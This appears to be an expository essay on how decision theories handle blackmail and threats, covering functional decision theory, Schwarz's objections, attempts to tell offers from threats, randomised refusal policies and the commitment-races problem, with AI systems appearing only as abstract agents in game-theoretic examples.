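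### Functional decision theory on blackmail

A functional decision theorist needs no separate reason to keep to her policy after the threat has been made, because she evaluates each act by asking what would follow if her decision procedure produced it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She is a perfect predictor and runs the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay. The victim receives a letter saying that the program is running.

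Causal and evidential reasoners both pay, since they are choosing between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and so runs the program. A functional reasoner loses $1,000 if her procedure is to pay when she gets the letter, because the blackmailer will have foreseen that and run the program. She loses nothing if her procedure is to refuse, because the blackmailer will have foreseen that and not run it. She therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

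Her answer can be the same if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of refusers. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a functional reasoner should still refuse when she knows that she is one of the mistakes. If the error rate is above 0.1 per cent, she should pay. (The paper has 0.011 per cent as an example of a rate at which she pays, apparently a slip for 0.11.)

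Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an argument from precommitment. Causal and evidential reasoners would both spend money beforehand to bind themselves to refuse. If binding oneself is rational, they argue, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had, which is cheaper and doesn't require foresight. They also think it would be odd for the correct theory of rational choice to advise an agent to stop following it as soon as possible. Their main argument, though, is that functional reasoners get more of what they want.

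### Counterfactual Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) had already analyzed a similar case, Counterfactual Blackmail, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. The victim in this problem is an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market.

1. A researcher who can predict AI systems perfectly from their source code gets hold of the agent's code.
2. She has a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. After its release it stays inactive for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the agent can stop it.
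3. She is very averse to risk, so she will release the virus only if she is confident that the agent will pay.
4. A causal reasoner that finds the virus already released compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of at least $150 million, and pays.
5. The researcher can tell this from the code, so she releases the virus and collects the money.

An agent that would refuse at the fourth step loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus. Even a causal reasoner would want to build an agent that refuses, if it could do so before the researcher read the code. Soares and Fallenstein therefore propose choosing whole policies, as in the revised updateless theory, and a causal reasoner with this one change refuses to pay.

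The change isn't enough in a variant called Retro Blackmail. Here the researcher already has the agent's original code, and the agent can rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. Becoming an agent that refuses to pay would help, because the researcher could work out from the original code that the agent would do this. But she is examining a copy, and a causal reasoner treats the copy's choices as independent of its own. If it expects the copy not to rewrite itself, it also expects blackmail, and it would rather be free to pay. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might spend up to $49 million to avoid becoming an agent that refuses.

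To avoid this, the agent must treat its decision as also determining what the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein thus separate two ideas that functional and updateless decision theorists usually combine: choosing a policy instead of an act, and treating all runs of the same procedure on the same input as one decision. They say nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory way to formalise the second.

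Treating correlated choices as connected doesn't always protect an agent from extortion, however. In the Evidential Blackmail problem, an agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is one, then asks the agent for $100 million if exactly one of two things is true: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't. An evidential reasoner who gets this request pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Its expected loss is $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that refuses. Causal and functional reasoners refuse, since paying can't prevent a scandal. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same problem with a termite-infested house and call it XOR Blackmail.

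### Doing well and choosing well

Schwarz, who reviewed the functional decision theory paper for a philosophy journal, illustrates the objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* with a blackmailer who demands only $1. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a single payment will keep it quiet. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting her victims but not infallible, and you are certain that you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. The functional reasoner says that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it.

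Whether refusers or payers do better depends on which people are compared. In Mechanical Blackmail with an error rate of 0.09 per cent, nine out of 10,000 people who would refuse get the letter and lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in all. All 10,000 people who would pay get it and lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in all. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two groups of 10,000, and the refusers lose less. Schwarz compares only people who are holding the letter, and among them each payer loses $999,000 less than each refuser.

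A defender replied in a comment on the review that if the predictor is perfect, a functional reasoner never receives the letter, so the situations in which she does worse are impossible. If the predictor is imperfect, they are possible but rare. Schwarz answered that he had meant the imperfect version. He accepted that selfish functional reasoners often do better on average across a population, but denied that this is the right test of a decision theory. He preferred to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was better.

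Schwarz also points out that the functional calculation is odd because the theorist evaluates refusing by looking at situations in which nobody refuses. Refusing looks good because it leads to not being blackmailed, but someone who isn't blackmailed has nothing to refuse.

Counting every run of a procedure as one decision can also make an agent worse off. In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So if he follows the theory too, he has a child and is miserable, while a causal reasoner in his place stays childless and is better off.

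A second post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, challenges the claim that functional reasoners do better in general. In Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everybody takes both boxes in the new game. Those who would take only the opaque box in the original get $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this game is more far-fetched than Newcomb's, so he doubts that one can say in advance which disposition will do better.

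Functional decision theorists answer that Newcomb's Revenge is unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, and the demon pays people for how they would behave in a different one. They claim only that their theory matches or beats its rivals in fair problems. They admit that they have no formal definition of fairness, and Schwarz thinks their informal one suits their theory too well to settle the matter. A commenter argued that real people constantly reward each other for being trustworthy, whereas revengeful demons are rare. That reply is better for practical purposes, but it makes the case for refusing blackmail depend on what the world happens to be like.

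According to Schwarz, a designer who wants an agent to resist blackmail can change what the agent cares about instead of giving it a new decision theory. If a victim is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, refusing is her best act even by the standards of causal decision theory, and blackmailers will leave her alone. In the nuclear game, her pride in refusing would have to be worth more than 100 points to her. A taste for revenge worth more than 101 points would likewise make a threatener's threats credible, so a designer would have to choose carefully which kind of stubbornness to build in.

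### Commitment instead of rational choice

Both sides agree that someone who can bind herself to refuse before any threat arrives should do so. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied tries to use this agreement to end their dispute. He suggests that people should make a "great commitment" now to do, in any future situation, whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. Decision theorists would go on studying which choices are rational, and commitment theorists would study what the great commitment covers. A person who refuses a blackmailer's demand could then say that she is keeping her earlier commitment, without claiming that refusal is the rational choice.

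This is close to Parfit's position, except that Schmied wants the agent to carry out the disastrous act knowingly. He tests the idea on a variant of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times has left you two boxes, and you must take one. The right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter. In the left-hand box you can see a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The predictor's rule was to put a bomb there only if he expected you to take the right-hand box. Taking the left-hand box is the policy with the better expected result, as long as avoiding hours of cleaning is worth a minute risk of death. A functional reasoner therefore takes the box with the bomb, and so does someone who has made the great commitment.

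The new description makes the act easier to understand, but the bomb is just as deadly. Kavka's second paradox also returns, since it isn't clear that a person can bind herself just by resolving to. Schmied compares this to deciding in the evening to get up early, which often works. He leaves it as an empirical question whether it would work when her life is at stake. Schwarz, who is sympathetic to the idea that ideally rational agents could bind themselves, says that an agent who has done so no longer decides anything when the time comes, but carries out the plan like an automaton.

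The great commitment also applies to both resisting threats and making them. If it would have been good to commit to nuclear blackmail, the great commitment includes that. One reader of the post on LessWrong wondered whether he had just committed himself to demanding $9 out of every $10 in the ultimatum game.

One commenter objected that the best decision procedure to have needn't produce rational acts, just as the best moral rules can require an act that isn't the best one available. Schmied disagreed. He had offered commitment theory as a way for the two camps to talk to each other, but he thinks the act that leaves the agent worse off is correct, and that defending this requires metaphysics. Dai objected to giving up the word "rational" so easily. He would prefer an account of rationality on which an agent can always just do what is rational, and he didn't want to stop looking for one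 until somebody had shown that none exists.

### When the threatener is a copy

A policy of refusing works only if the threatener foresees the refusal. An ordinary blackmailer would need unusual insight to foresee it, which is why these stories rely on near-perfect predictors. A copy can do so more easily. Before she makes a threat, she can ask what she would do if she received one, and in answering she runs the victim's decision procedure on the victim's input. This makes it much more natural for the functional reasoner to claim that if the victim's answer to the threat had been different, the prediction would have been different too. The copy serves the same purpose as the stolen code in Retro Blackmail. The claim requires only that the copy predict the victim by reasoning as the victim would, even if the two act differently in their different roles.

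The similarity between copies also removes most of the case for carrying out exploitative threats, because that case assumes that threatening is the best policy. Exact copies without roles do better if neither threatens, and copies with an even chance of each role do better with the fair policy if they choose before learning their roles. The best policy includes no threat in either case, so the question of whether it would be rational to carry one out does not arise.

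How the shared policy answers a threat matters only if the leader reconsiders once she knows her role, because a leader who can be trusted to stay fair won't threaten. If she can see that the follower would comply, she threatens, and the policy yields 2.5 on average. If she can see that the follower would refuse, her best remaining choice is to copy the follower, and both get 3. Being ready to refuse therefore raises each one's average payoff by half a point. But if the leader sometimes threatens by mistake, with probability *e*, a policy of refusing yields only 3 − 103*e* on average, which is better than complying only if *e* is below about 0.49 per cent.

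If a threat from an apparent copy does arrive, either the copy correctly foresaw that the victim would comply, or the copy isn't exact, or the copy made the threat without checking how the victim would respond. A victim who is in fact about to refuse has evidence that the prediction her policy relied on has failed. Likeness therefore supports refusing most strongly when the players are so alike that no threat is ever made.

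None of this makes a good policy any more rational to carry out when the time comes to act. Once the threat has arrived or failed, following the policy harms the player just as much whether or not the other player is a copy. Parfit could give the same verdict on the coconut if the two people on his island were copies. In the discussion of his own post, Schmied similarly distinguishes negotiating well with similar agents from keeping a commitment that now goes against one's interests. The first depends on what one assumes about the other agents' choices when considering one's own, and an ordinary evidential reasoner can already do it. The second depends on how one relates to one's past self. An evidential reasoner who cooperates with her copy in the plain dilemma will therefore still give in to a binding threat from that copy, because by then she has seen the threat and refusing would only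 be evidence of a worse outcome.

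## Answering offers but refusing threats

Yudkowsky's answer to a blackmailer is to be someone whom nobody gains by threatening. In a comment on Armstrong's post about the Baron, he tentatively proposed that an agent should respond to offers but not to threats. He later supported this with an argument about "rocks", players who do the same thing whatever the other player does or threatens to do.

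### Doing at least as well as a rock

Suppose the rock always defects. A player who meets it gets 1 by defecting and −100 by nuking, so she has no reason to threaten it. In a passage quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, Yudkowsky argues that a player would threaten to nuke only if she predicted that her opponent would respond by cooperating. An opponent who responds this way gets 0, while the rock gets 1. Behaving like a rock is easy, so an agent that would otherwise do worse than a rock should behave like one.

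But a rock also misses opportunities to cooperate. Two players who can read each other's code can move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, which raises each payoff from 1 to 3, but only if they respond to each other. Yudkowsky therefore wants an agent that can respond to offers to cooperate but cannot respond to threats. FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, behaves this way. It cooperates with its own copy and defects against ThreatBot.

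Yudkowsky points to another difference between trade and extortion. Both parties to a trade want it to happen, so both will help arrange it. A victim of extortion would rather never have met the extorter, so she has no reason to help him make his threat understood.

Payoffs alone can't distinguish a threat from a hard bargain. Suppose you are negotiating over an artwork with someone who would gain $1 million from the deal and values her life at $1 billion. A 10 per cent chance that you will refuse the deal costs her $100,000 on average, and so does a 0.01 per cent chance that you will shoot her. Yudkowsky accepts that the two have a similar impact on her but says that decision theory should treat them differently, so his rule needs some other way to tell them apart.

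### Finding the baseline

Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a LessWrong post, considers defining blackmail relative to a baseline, or "default", which is what would have happened if the other person had left you alone. A blackmailer leaves you with two options that are both worse for you than the baseline, one of which is better for him. In ordinary bargaining, the options you now have are better for you than the baseline. If the baseline is mutual defection, the exploitative threat in the nuclear game is blackmail, and a promise to cooperate with cooperators is an offer.

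Nesov doubts this settles the matter. By the time you face a blackmailer, the baseline can no longer happen, so he asks why it should affect your decision. But without a baseline, someone who refrains from blowing up your car seems to have done you a favour. He suspects that people just call a situation "blackmail" when their intuition tells them not to cooperate. If so, the rule "don't give in to blackmail" is little help to an agent that lacks the intuition.

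The commenters tried the idea on harder cases, such as a stranger who will rescue a drowning child only if you pay her $1,000. If the baseline is that she does nothing, this is an offer, but it feels like blackmail because she ought to save the child anyway. One commenter proposed defining extortion as demanding payment for something you should do for free. That gives the right answer here, but people with different moral views will disagree about which demands are extortionate.

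Another commenter suggested setting the baseline by a prediction instead of a moral norm. It would be what the other person would do if she didn't think you could respond to incentives. A kind stranger would save the child, so her demand for $1,000 is blackmail. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would let the child drown, so the same demand from the AI is a trade.

When firefighters go on strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering people, because each judges the other's behaviour against the deal it thinks it should have had. One commenter compared this to Chicken. If the baseline is that both sides give way, each makes the other worse off by standing firm, so both are blackmailers when neither gives way. The prediction test depends on whether the firefighters would have stopped work at their current pay even if the city couldn't respond, and the two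 sides are unlikely to agree on that either.

Refusing every demand that sounds like a threat can be a mistake. A bank that tells a mortgage borrower to pay or lose her house would repossess it to recover its money even if she couldn't respond, so she would lose her home if she ignored the demand on principle. One LessWrong reader therefore suggested that a demand is a threat only if following through would leave the person who made it worse off than if they had never made it.

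By this test, nuking a defector is a threat, but defecting against one isn't, because defecting is the best reply anyway. The test also classes rejecting an unfair offer as a threat, since a responder who rejects $1 out of $10 in the ultimatum game makes herself a dollar poorer. Another reader pointed out that the same payoffs could describe two people dividing what they had earned together, or a robber who will burn a merchant's silks unless the merchant gives him a share.

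A threatener could also beat the prediction test by changing her own preferences. If she made herself enjoy hurting you, she would do it even if you couldn't respond, and her threat would look like an offer to stop. In the nuclear game, her enjoyment of nuking defectors would have to be worth more than 101 points. The commenter who described this trick suggested considering what she would have done before the change, since she wouldn't have changed herself if she hadn't expected you to respond. This requires knowing how she got her preferences, and someone who made herself cruel may be hard to distinguish from someone who was always cruel.

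| Demand | If the baseline is that the other side does nothing | If it is what the other side would do to someone who couldn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay me and I'll save the child" | Offer | Threat from a kind stranger, offer from an indifferent one |
| "Raise our pay or we strike" | Depends on whether "nothing" means working or not working | Offer if they would have stopped work anyway |
| "Pay the mortgage or lose the house" | Threat | Not a threat |
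| "Pay me or I'll hurt you", from someone who made herself enjoy it | Threat | Offer, unless you consider her earlier preferences |

The prediction test is especially awkward with a copy, because she predicts your response by asking how she would respond. To imagine her believing that you can't respond to incentives, you have to imagine that she is wrong about herself or doesn't know that you are her copy.

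### Armstrong's attempts at a definition

Armstrong tried to define blackmail by its structure. The blackmailer does something that is bad for him in itself and makes sense only if it forces the victim to do what he wants. The victim would rather the blackmailer couldn't do such things.

He tested this definition in another story about the Baron and the Countess. The Countess owns Hermes's left winged sandal, and the Baron has seen the right one in a shop. He has no use for it, but he plans to buy it before she can and sell it to her at a higher price. This fits the definition, although it looks more like sharp business practice than blackmail. A later move also fits the definition. The Baron has spent 19.98 silver pieces on getting a sandal, and he binds himself to accept no less than 20. He would still profit at 19.99, so he makes the commitment only to get more money out of her.

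In another attempt at a definition, Armstrong added the condition that if the victim resists and the extorter carries out his threat, she must end up worse off than if he had done nothing. This excludes the ordinary threat to walk away from a deal, which leaves the other party where she started. But the condition again depends on a baseline, and Armstrong thought disagreements about the baseline were a main reason extortion is hard to identify. He thought it mattered more that people settle on some baseline than that they find exactly the right one, because they can adjust their behaviour once they know what it is. He also separated extortion from unfairness. By his definition, many boycotts during the American civil rights movement might count as extortion, even though their aim was fair treatment.

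One reader suggested a test close to Yudkowsky's argument. The target of extortion is better off if others know that she won't respond, while a trader is better off if they know that she will. The rock fits this test, since nobody threatens it or trades with it.

The test doesn't settle the price, however. The Countess benefits if the Baron knows she is willing to buy the sandal. She also benefits if he knows she won't pay more than the lowest price he would accept, so that she would refuse to pay 20 pieces if he would take 19.99. But if she refuses every higher price, she is demanding the entire gain from the trade. The Baron has the same reason to refuse every price below the highest she would pay. To decide which refusals are reasonable, they need some idea of how to divide the gain fairly.

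### Refusing just often enough

In a work of fiction, Yudkowsky described a way to defend a fair division, and Mikhail Samin presented it on LessWrong as a general response to threats. Suppose two players have $10 to divide in the ultimatum game, and the responder thinks an even split is fair. She could accept $5 or more and reject anything less. The proposer then has no reason to offer less, but if he does, she gets nothing.

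She can do better by sometimes accepting low offers. If he offers her $4, he keeps $6 when she accepts, so she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. He then expects slightly less than the $5 he would get from an even split. If he offers $1, he keeps $9 when she accepts, so she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9.

| Offer to the responder | She accepts with a probability just under | Proposer's expected payoff | Responder's expected payoff |
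|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always accepts | $5 | $5 |
| $4 | 5/6 | Just under $5 | About $3.33 |
| $3 | 5/7 | Just under $5 | About $2.14 |
| $2 | 5/8 | Just under $5 | About $1.25 |
| $1 | 5/9 | Just under $5 | About $0.56 |

Yudkowsky recommends going a little further below the limit as offers become more unfair, so that greedier proposers gain less. He doesn't want the responder to punish them more than that, because an unfair offer might be an honest mistake.

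The method also works for proposers, who can agree to a responder's demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. It also limits the harm from disagreements about fairness. If the proposer sincerely believes he deserves $6, the deal fails only about one time in six. Larger disagreements still prevent most deals. If each player thinks she deserves $8, a responder who is offered $2 accepts less than a quarter of the time. One commenter worried that people have far more to disagree about in the real world, which could make the method almost as bad as never giving in. The players could revise their ideas of fairness after repeated failures, but a player who did so might again be open to exploitation.

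Another difficulty is that the proposer may be able to make a second offer. He could offer $1 first and, if the responder rejects it, offer $5. She would accept the first offer about five times in nine, so on average he would get about $7.20 and she would get $2.80. Samin suggests that she reject every early offer, make counteroffers and randomise only when the proposer reaches his best offer. A commenter replied that people sometimes have good reasons to improve an offer, such as another deal failing, and the responder may be unable to tell this from a bargaining tactic.

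Samin applies the same idea to threats. In the nuclear game, suppose the victim considers mutual cooperation fair, with 3 points for each player. If she complies with nuclear blackmail with probability *p*, the threatener's expected payoff is

5*p* − 100(1 − *p*).

This is below 3 when *p* is below 103/105, or about 98.1 per cent. The victim therefore needs to refuse only slightly more than 1.9 per cent of threats to make blackmail worse than cooperation. If someone threatens her anyway, she loses about 1.9 points on average, compared with 0 if she always complied and 100 if she always refused.

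A larger threat hardly increases this loss. If ruin gives both players −*L*, the victim must refuse with probability just above 2/(5 + *L*), so her average loss is about 2*L*/(5 + *L*), which is always less than 2. As the punishment gets worse, she can deter the threatener by refusing less often. Her loss stays small only because the threatener suffers as much as she does. If ruin leaves him at −10 and her at −100, and she still considers 3 each fair, she must refuse more than 2/15 of the time and loses about 13.3 points on average.

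The policy also remains better than always complying at a much higher rate of mistaken threats than outright refusal does. When copies had an even chance of leading or following, always refusing was better than always complying only if leaders threatened by mistake less than about 0.49 per cent of the time. If followers randomise instead, a leader who threatens by mistake loses almost nothing on average and the follower loses about 4.9 points, so the limit rises to about 20 per cent.

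The threatener has to know how often the target will refuse, and the target must be willing to accept ruin whenever the die roll requires her to refuse. The dispute about whether refusing is rational once the threat has arrived still applies to those occasions, though there are far fewer of them. If she knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, she can't calculate the right probability, and Samin recommends refusing outright.

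### When the threatener is the rock

A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her should swerve. The boulder isn't trying to influence her, and refusing to move won't make other boulders less likely to fall. But if she swerves for boulders, other people have an incentive to seem just as unable to change course. They might bind themselves in advance, or send a representative with no authority to negotiate, as some companies do with their customer service staff.

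Samin replies that she should swerve for natural boulders but not for ones that someone made or sent to get her out of the way. If someone became a boulder because he expected people to swerve, he is making a threat. The distinction is sensible, but it caused trouble with the cruel threatener too. To apply it, the driver has to know why the boulder is there, and the other person may have good reason to hide that.

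*Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* reverses Yudkowsky's argument. The questioner claims he has a good reason to nuke a rock that always defects, because he wants his other victims to know that they can't escape by turning themselves into rocks. He is now a rock too, one that always threatens. Should his victim refuse, which would ruin them both, or cooperate and get 0?

If everyone else submits, his policy leaves him better off as long as fewer than about 3.8 per cent of the players he meets are rocks, the same limit given earlier for defiance. If he spared the rocks, victims could see this and become rocks themselves, raising their payoffs from 0 to 1. Some people defend criminal punishment in a similar way. When Samin suggested that smarter agents would ignore threats of punishment, a commenter answered that the state would still punish them because other people were watching.

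Yudkowsky's argument excludes opponents who want to punish particular decision procedures and will accept a loss to do so. The rock-nuker is such an opponent, so he doesn't refute the argument as stated. But the argument then leaves out an important case, because threateners have much the same reason to nuke rocks as victims have for becoming rocks.

Another LessWrong example concerns a town where hypnotic suggestions are unbreakable. A new mayor with dark secrets has himself hypnotised on a live video stream so that he can never give in to blackmail, and the blackmailers leave him alone. Other mayors copy him. Before the next mayor takes office, the local crime boss sends her a video of himself being hypnotised to blackmail her even if she has been hypnotised too. If she still gets hypnotised, she only guarantees that he will carry out his threat.

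The mayor could have resolved earlier never to watch such videos, the crime boss could have resolved to ignore that resolution, and so on. Each can also try to hide what they know. One commenter recommends that if a blackmailer pretends not to have heard of the victim's commitment, or erases it from his memory, she should act as though he had heard of it, because otherwise she would reward his ignorance. But the blackmailer could likewise act as though she had heard of his own commitment, even if she hadn't.

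One reply to the puzzle models the mayor and the crime boss as programs that output 0 or 1. The result is clear if one program has a fixed output and the other responds to it, but if each first tries to work out the other's response, they may simulate each other forever. The code doesn't show whether a 1 means blackmail or resistance to blackmail, so an argument based only on the code can't favour the victim.

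### What might favour the victim

Some features of threats might still break this symmetry. A critic of Samin's argument mentioned that targets could cooperate with one another. In the nuclear game, if enough of them refuse together, the threatener never recovers what he loses by punishing them. The critic wasn't convinced that the balance made threats unimportant, and thought other factors might favour threateners. For example, a threatener might be able to bear ruin more easily than his victim.

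Another writer described threatening and refusing as the commitments of two rival factions, one that punishes threateners and one that punishes refusal. Threatening or refusing goes badly when the stronger faction punishes it. The outcome then depends on how people build and coordinate the factions, so no general principle of rationality decides it.

Players who expect to meet others like themselves have a better reason to refuse threats than to make them, because two threateners ruin each other, while two players who refuse threats can still cooperate. The argument is weaker for copies assigned the roles of leader and follower, because threatening as leader and complying as follower is only somewhat worse than cooperating.

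Nobody has derived the refusal of threats from a formal decision theory. Yudkowsky has said that he and his colleagues published no paper on the nature of extortion partly because too many problems remain unsolved. When Dai questioned whether Yudkowsky's reasoning could be generalised, Yudkowsky replied that he had been describing properties a solution should have and didn't know how to derive one from first principles. The randomised policy is a precise answer, but it assumes the players already know what is fair and which demands are threats.

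### The race to commit

If a commitment works only against someone who hasn't already committed, committing early is an advantage. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) raises a concern about agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and don't care how their options arose. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

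Kokotajlo explains that "first" refers to how much each agent has learned about the other, not to clock time. Each learns gradually, perhaps just by thinking about what the other will do. If one discovers that the other has committed to going straight, it will swerve, so each has a reason to commit before it learns too much. Both would be better off if both thought for longer, but each may gain by stopping sooner than the other. As a result, both may commit in ignorance and crash.

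In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what bullying is. One defines it as demanding more than Nash's bargaining solution allows, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution allows, which gives both players the same fraction of their largest possible gain. In the symmetric nuclear game, both solutions give 3 each. But if ruin leaves the first player at −10 and the second at −100, Nash's solution gives them 5 and 0, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 4.41 and 0.88. If the first insists on Nash's division and the second punishes any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky share, they ruin each other over a difference of about 0.59 points in the first player's share.

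Yudkowsky replied that commitment races occur only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. He would answer an unfair demand with the randomised policy regardless of when the other player committed to the demand. A player who expects this has no reason to rush to commit.

Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he worried that the AI systems people build might not. He expected that experts asked for an account of rationality would suggest one in which an agent makes its best reply to its opponent, which is what a bully wants. Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He thought the answer might be a messy mixture of racing and cooperation, in which everyone tries to make good commitments as quickly as possible.

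A player can also try to avoid the commitment race by refusing to observe what her opponent does. One commenter noted that if a driver wears a blindfold, her opponent gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel. But Kokotajlo considered wearing the blindfold a kind of commitment too, because the driver has decided to act on what she already believes. If two drivers put on blindfolds because each expects the other to be watching, they can still crash.

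Another proposal is to slow everyone down with a public register, where each commitment would become binding only after a fixed delay. The register would help only if people found it more convenient or more credible than committing elsewhere, which the proposal describes as the hardest part to arrange.

### Whether a program can commit first

Nesov objected that a program whose code is already fixed can't commit first or second, so there seems to be no race. Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless decision theories, accepts that each program's output is already determined. But the programs still have to work out what those outputs are. If one program settles on its output after a short computation and the other keeps running until it has predicted that output, the second program's choice can depend on the first's. Soto says that the first program has then moved earlier in "logical time".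 On this view, the code determines the order, and the race happens when people or earlier programs decide what code to run.

Soto argues that even updateless agents, which choose the policy that looks best from before they learned their situation, can race to commit. They have to decide in advance which later information should affect their actions. If an agent's action depends on what its opponent does, it can avoid a crash, but the opponent may exploit this. Ignoring the opponent prevents this manipulation but risks a crash. The better policy depends on the agent's prior beliefs about its opponents, so agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

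An updateless policy can fail in the game of threats. Suppose two players each believe beforehand that the other has a 1 per cent chance of threatening, and treat this as independent of their own choice. Each expects 3.95 from threatening and 2.97 from yielding. If both commit to threatening on this basis, each gets −100.

Yudkowsky objected to any suggestion that updateless agents are afraid of information. He said they can learn whatever they like, because they respond to what they learn as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said this doesn't help if the earlier self had a bad prior. An agent also can't solve the problem by learning everything and then deciding what to ignore. An opponent may be able to exploit that decision if it depends on what the agent has learned, and otherwise the agent is back to relying on its prior.

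### Racing against a copy

A player can't commit earlier than an exact copy who has the same inputs. If she stops thinking and commits after a thousand steps, so does the copy, and neither has learned of the other's commitment. The same happens if she stops after ten steps. In a 2009 online discussion, someone similarly argued that an agent reasoning from its correlation with others can't always gain by thinking less, because its opponents may then decide to think less too.

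Becoming cleverer doesn't help either. Soto compares the situation to playing Go against a copy of yourself, which gets no easier as you improve. He used the comparison to question whether highly intelligent agents would necessarily find it easy to cooperate, since their opponents would also be better at finding ways to get a larger share. But neither of two exact copies can get a larger share unless something makes them act differently. If they see this, they have no reason to hurry to commit. A causal reasoner may still hurry, because she treats the time of her copy's commitment as fixed and thinks she can commit first.

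A small difference in the players' estimates is enough to bring the race back. If two players use the same procedure and each treats the other's choice as independent, then, as before, each threatens in the game of threats if she puts the other's probability of threatening below 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If one estimates it at 1 per cent and the other at 3 per cent, the first threatens and gets 5, while the second yields and gets 0.

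A difference in timing can have the same effect. Suppose each copy sees a private signal of whether she is ahead. The signals are usually opposite, but with probability *m* both show "ahead", and with probability *m* both show "behind". If the copies threaten when ahead and yield when behind, each has an expected payoff of 2.5 − 102*m*. If they choose a policy before seeing the signals, they do better by ignoring the signals and cooperating, which gives each a payoff of 3.

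Once a copy has seen "ahead", the probability that the other has seen it too is 2*m*. If she expects the other to follow the signals and now considers only her own prospects, she does better by threatening when 2*m* is below 1/51. When the signal is less reliable than that, she is too likely to meet another threatener. Copies are therefore more tempted to race when they can tell more reliably which of them is ahead.
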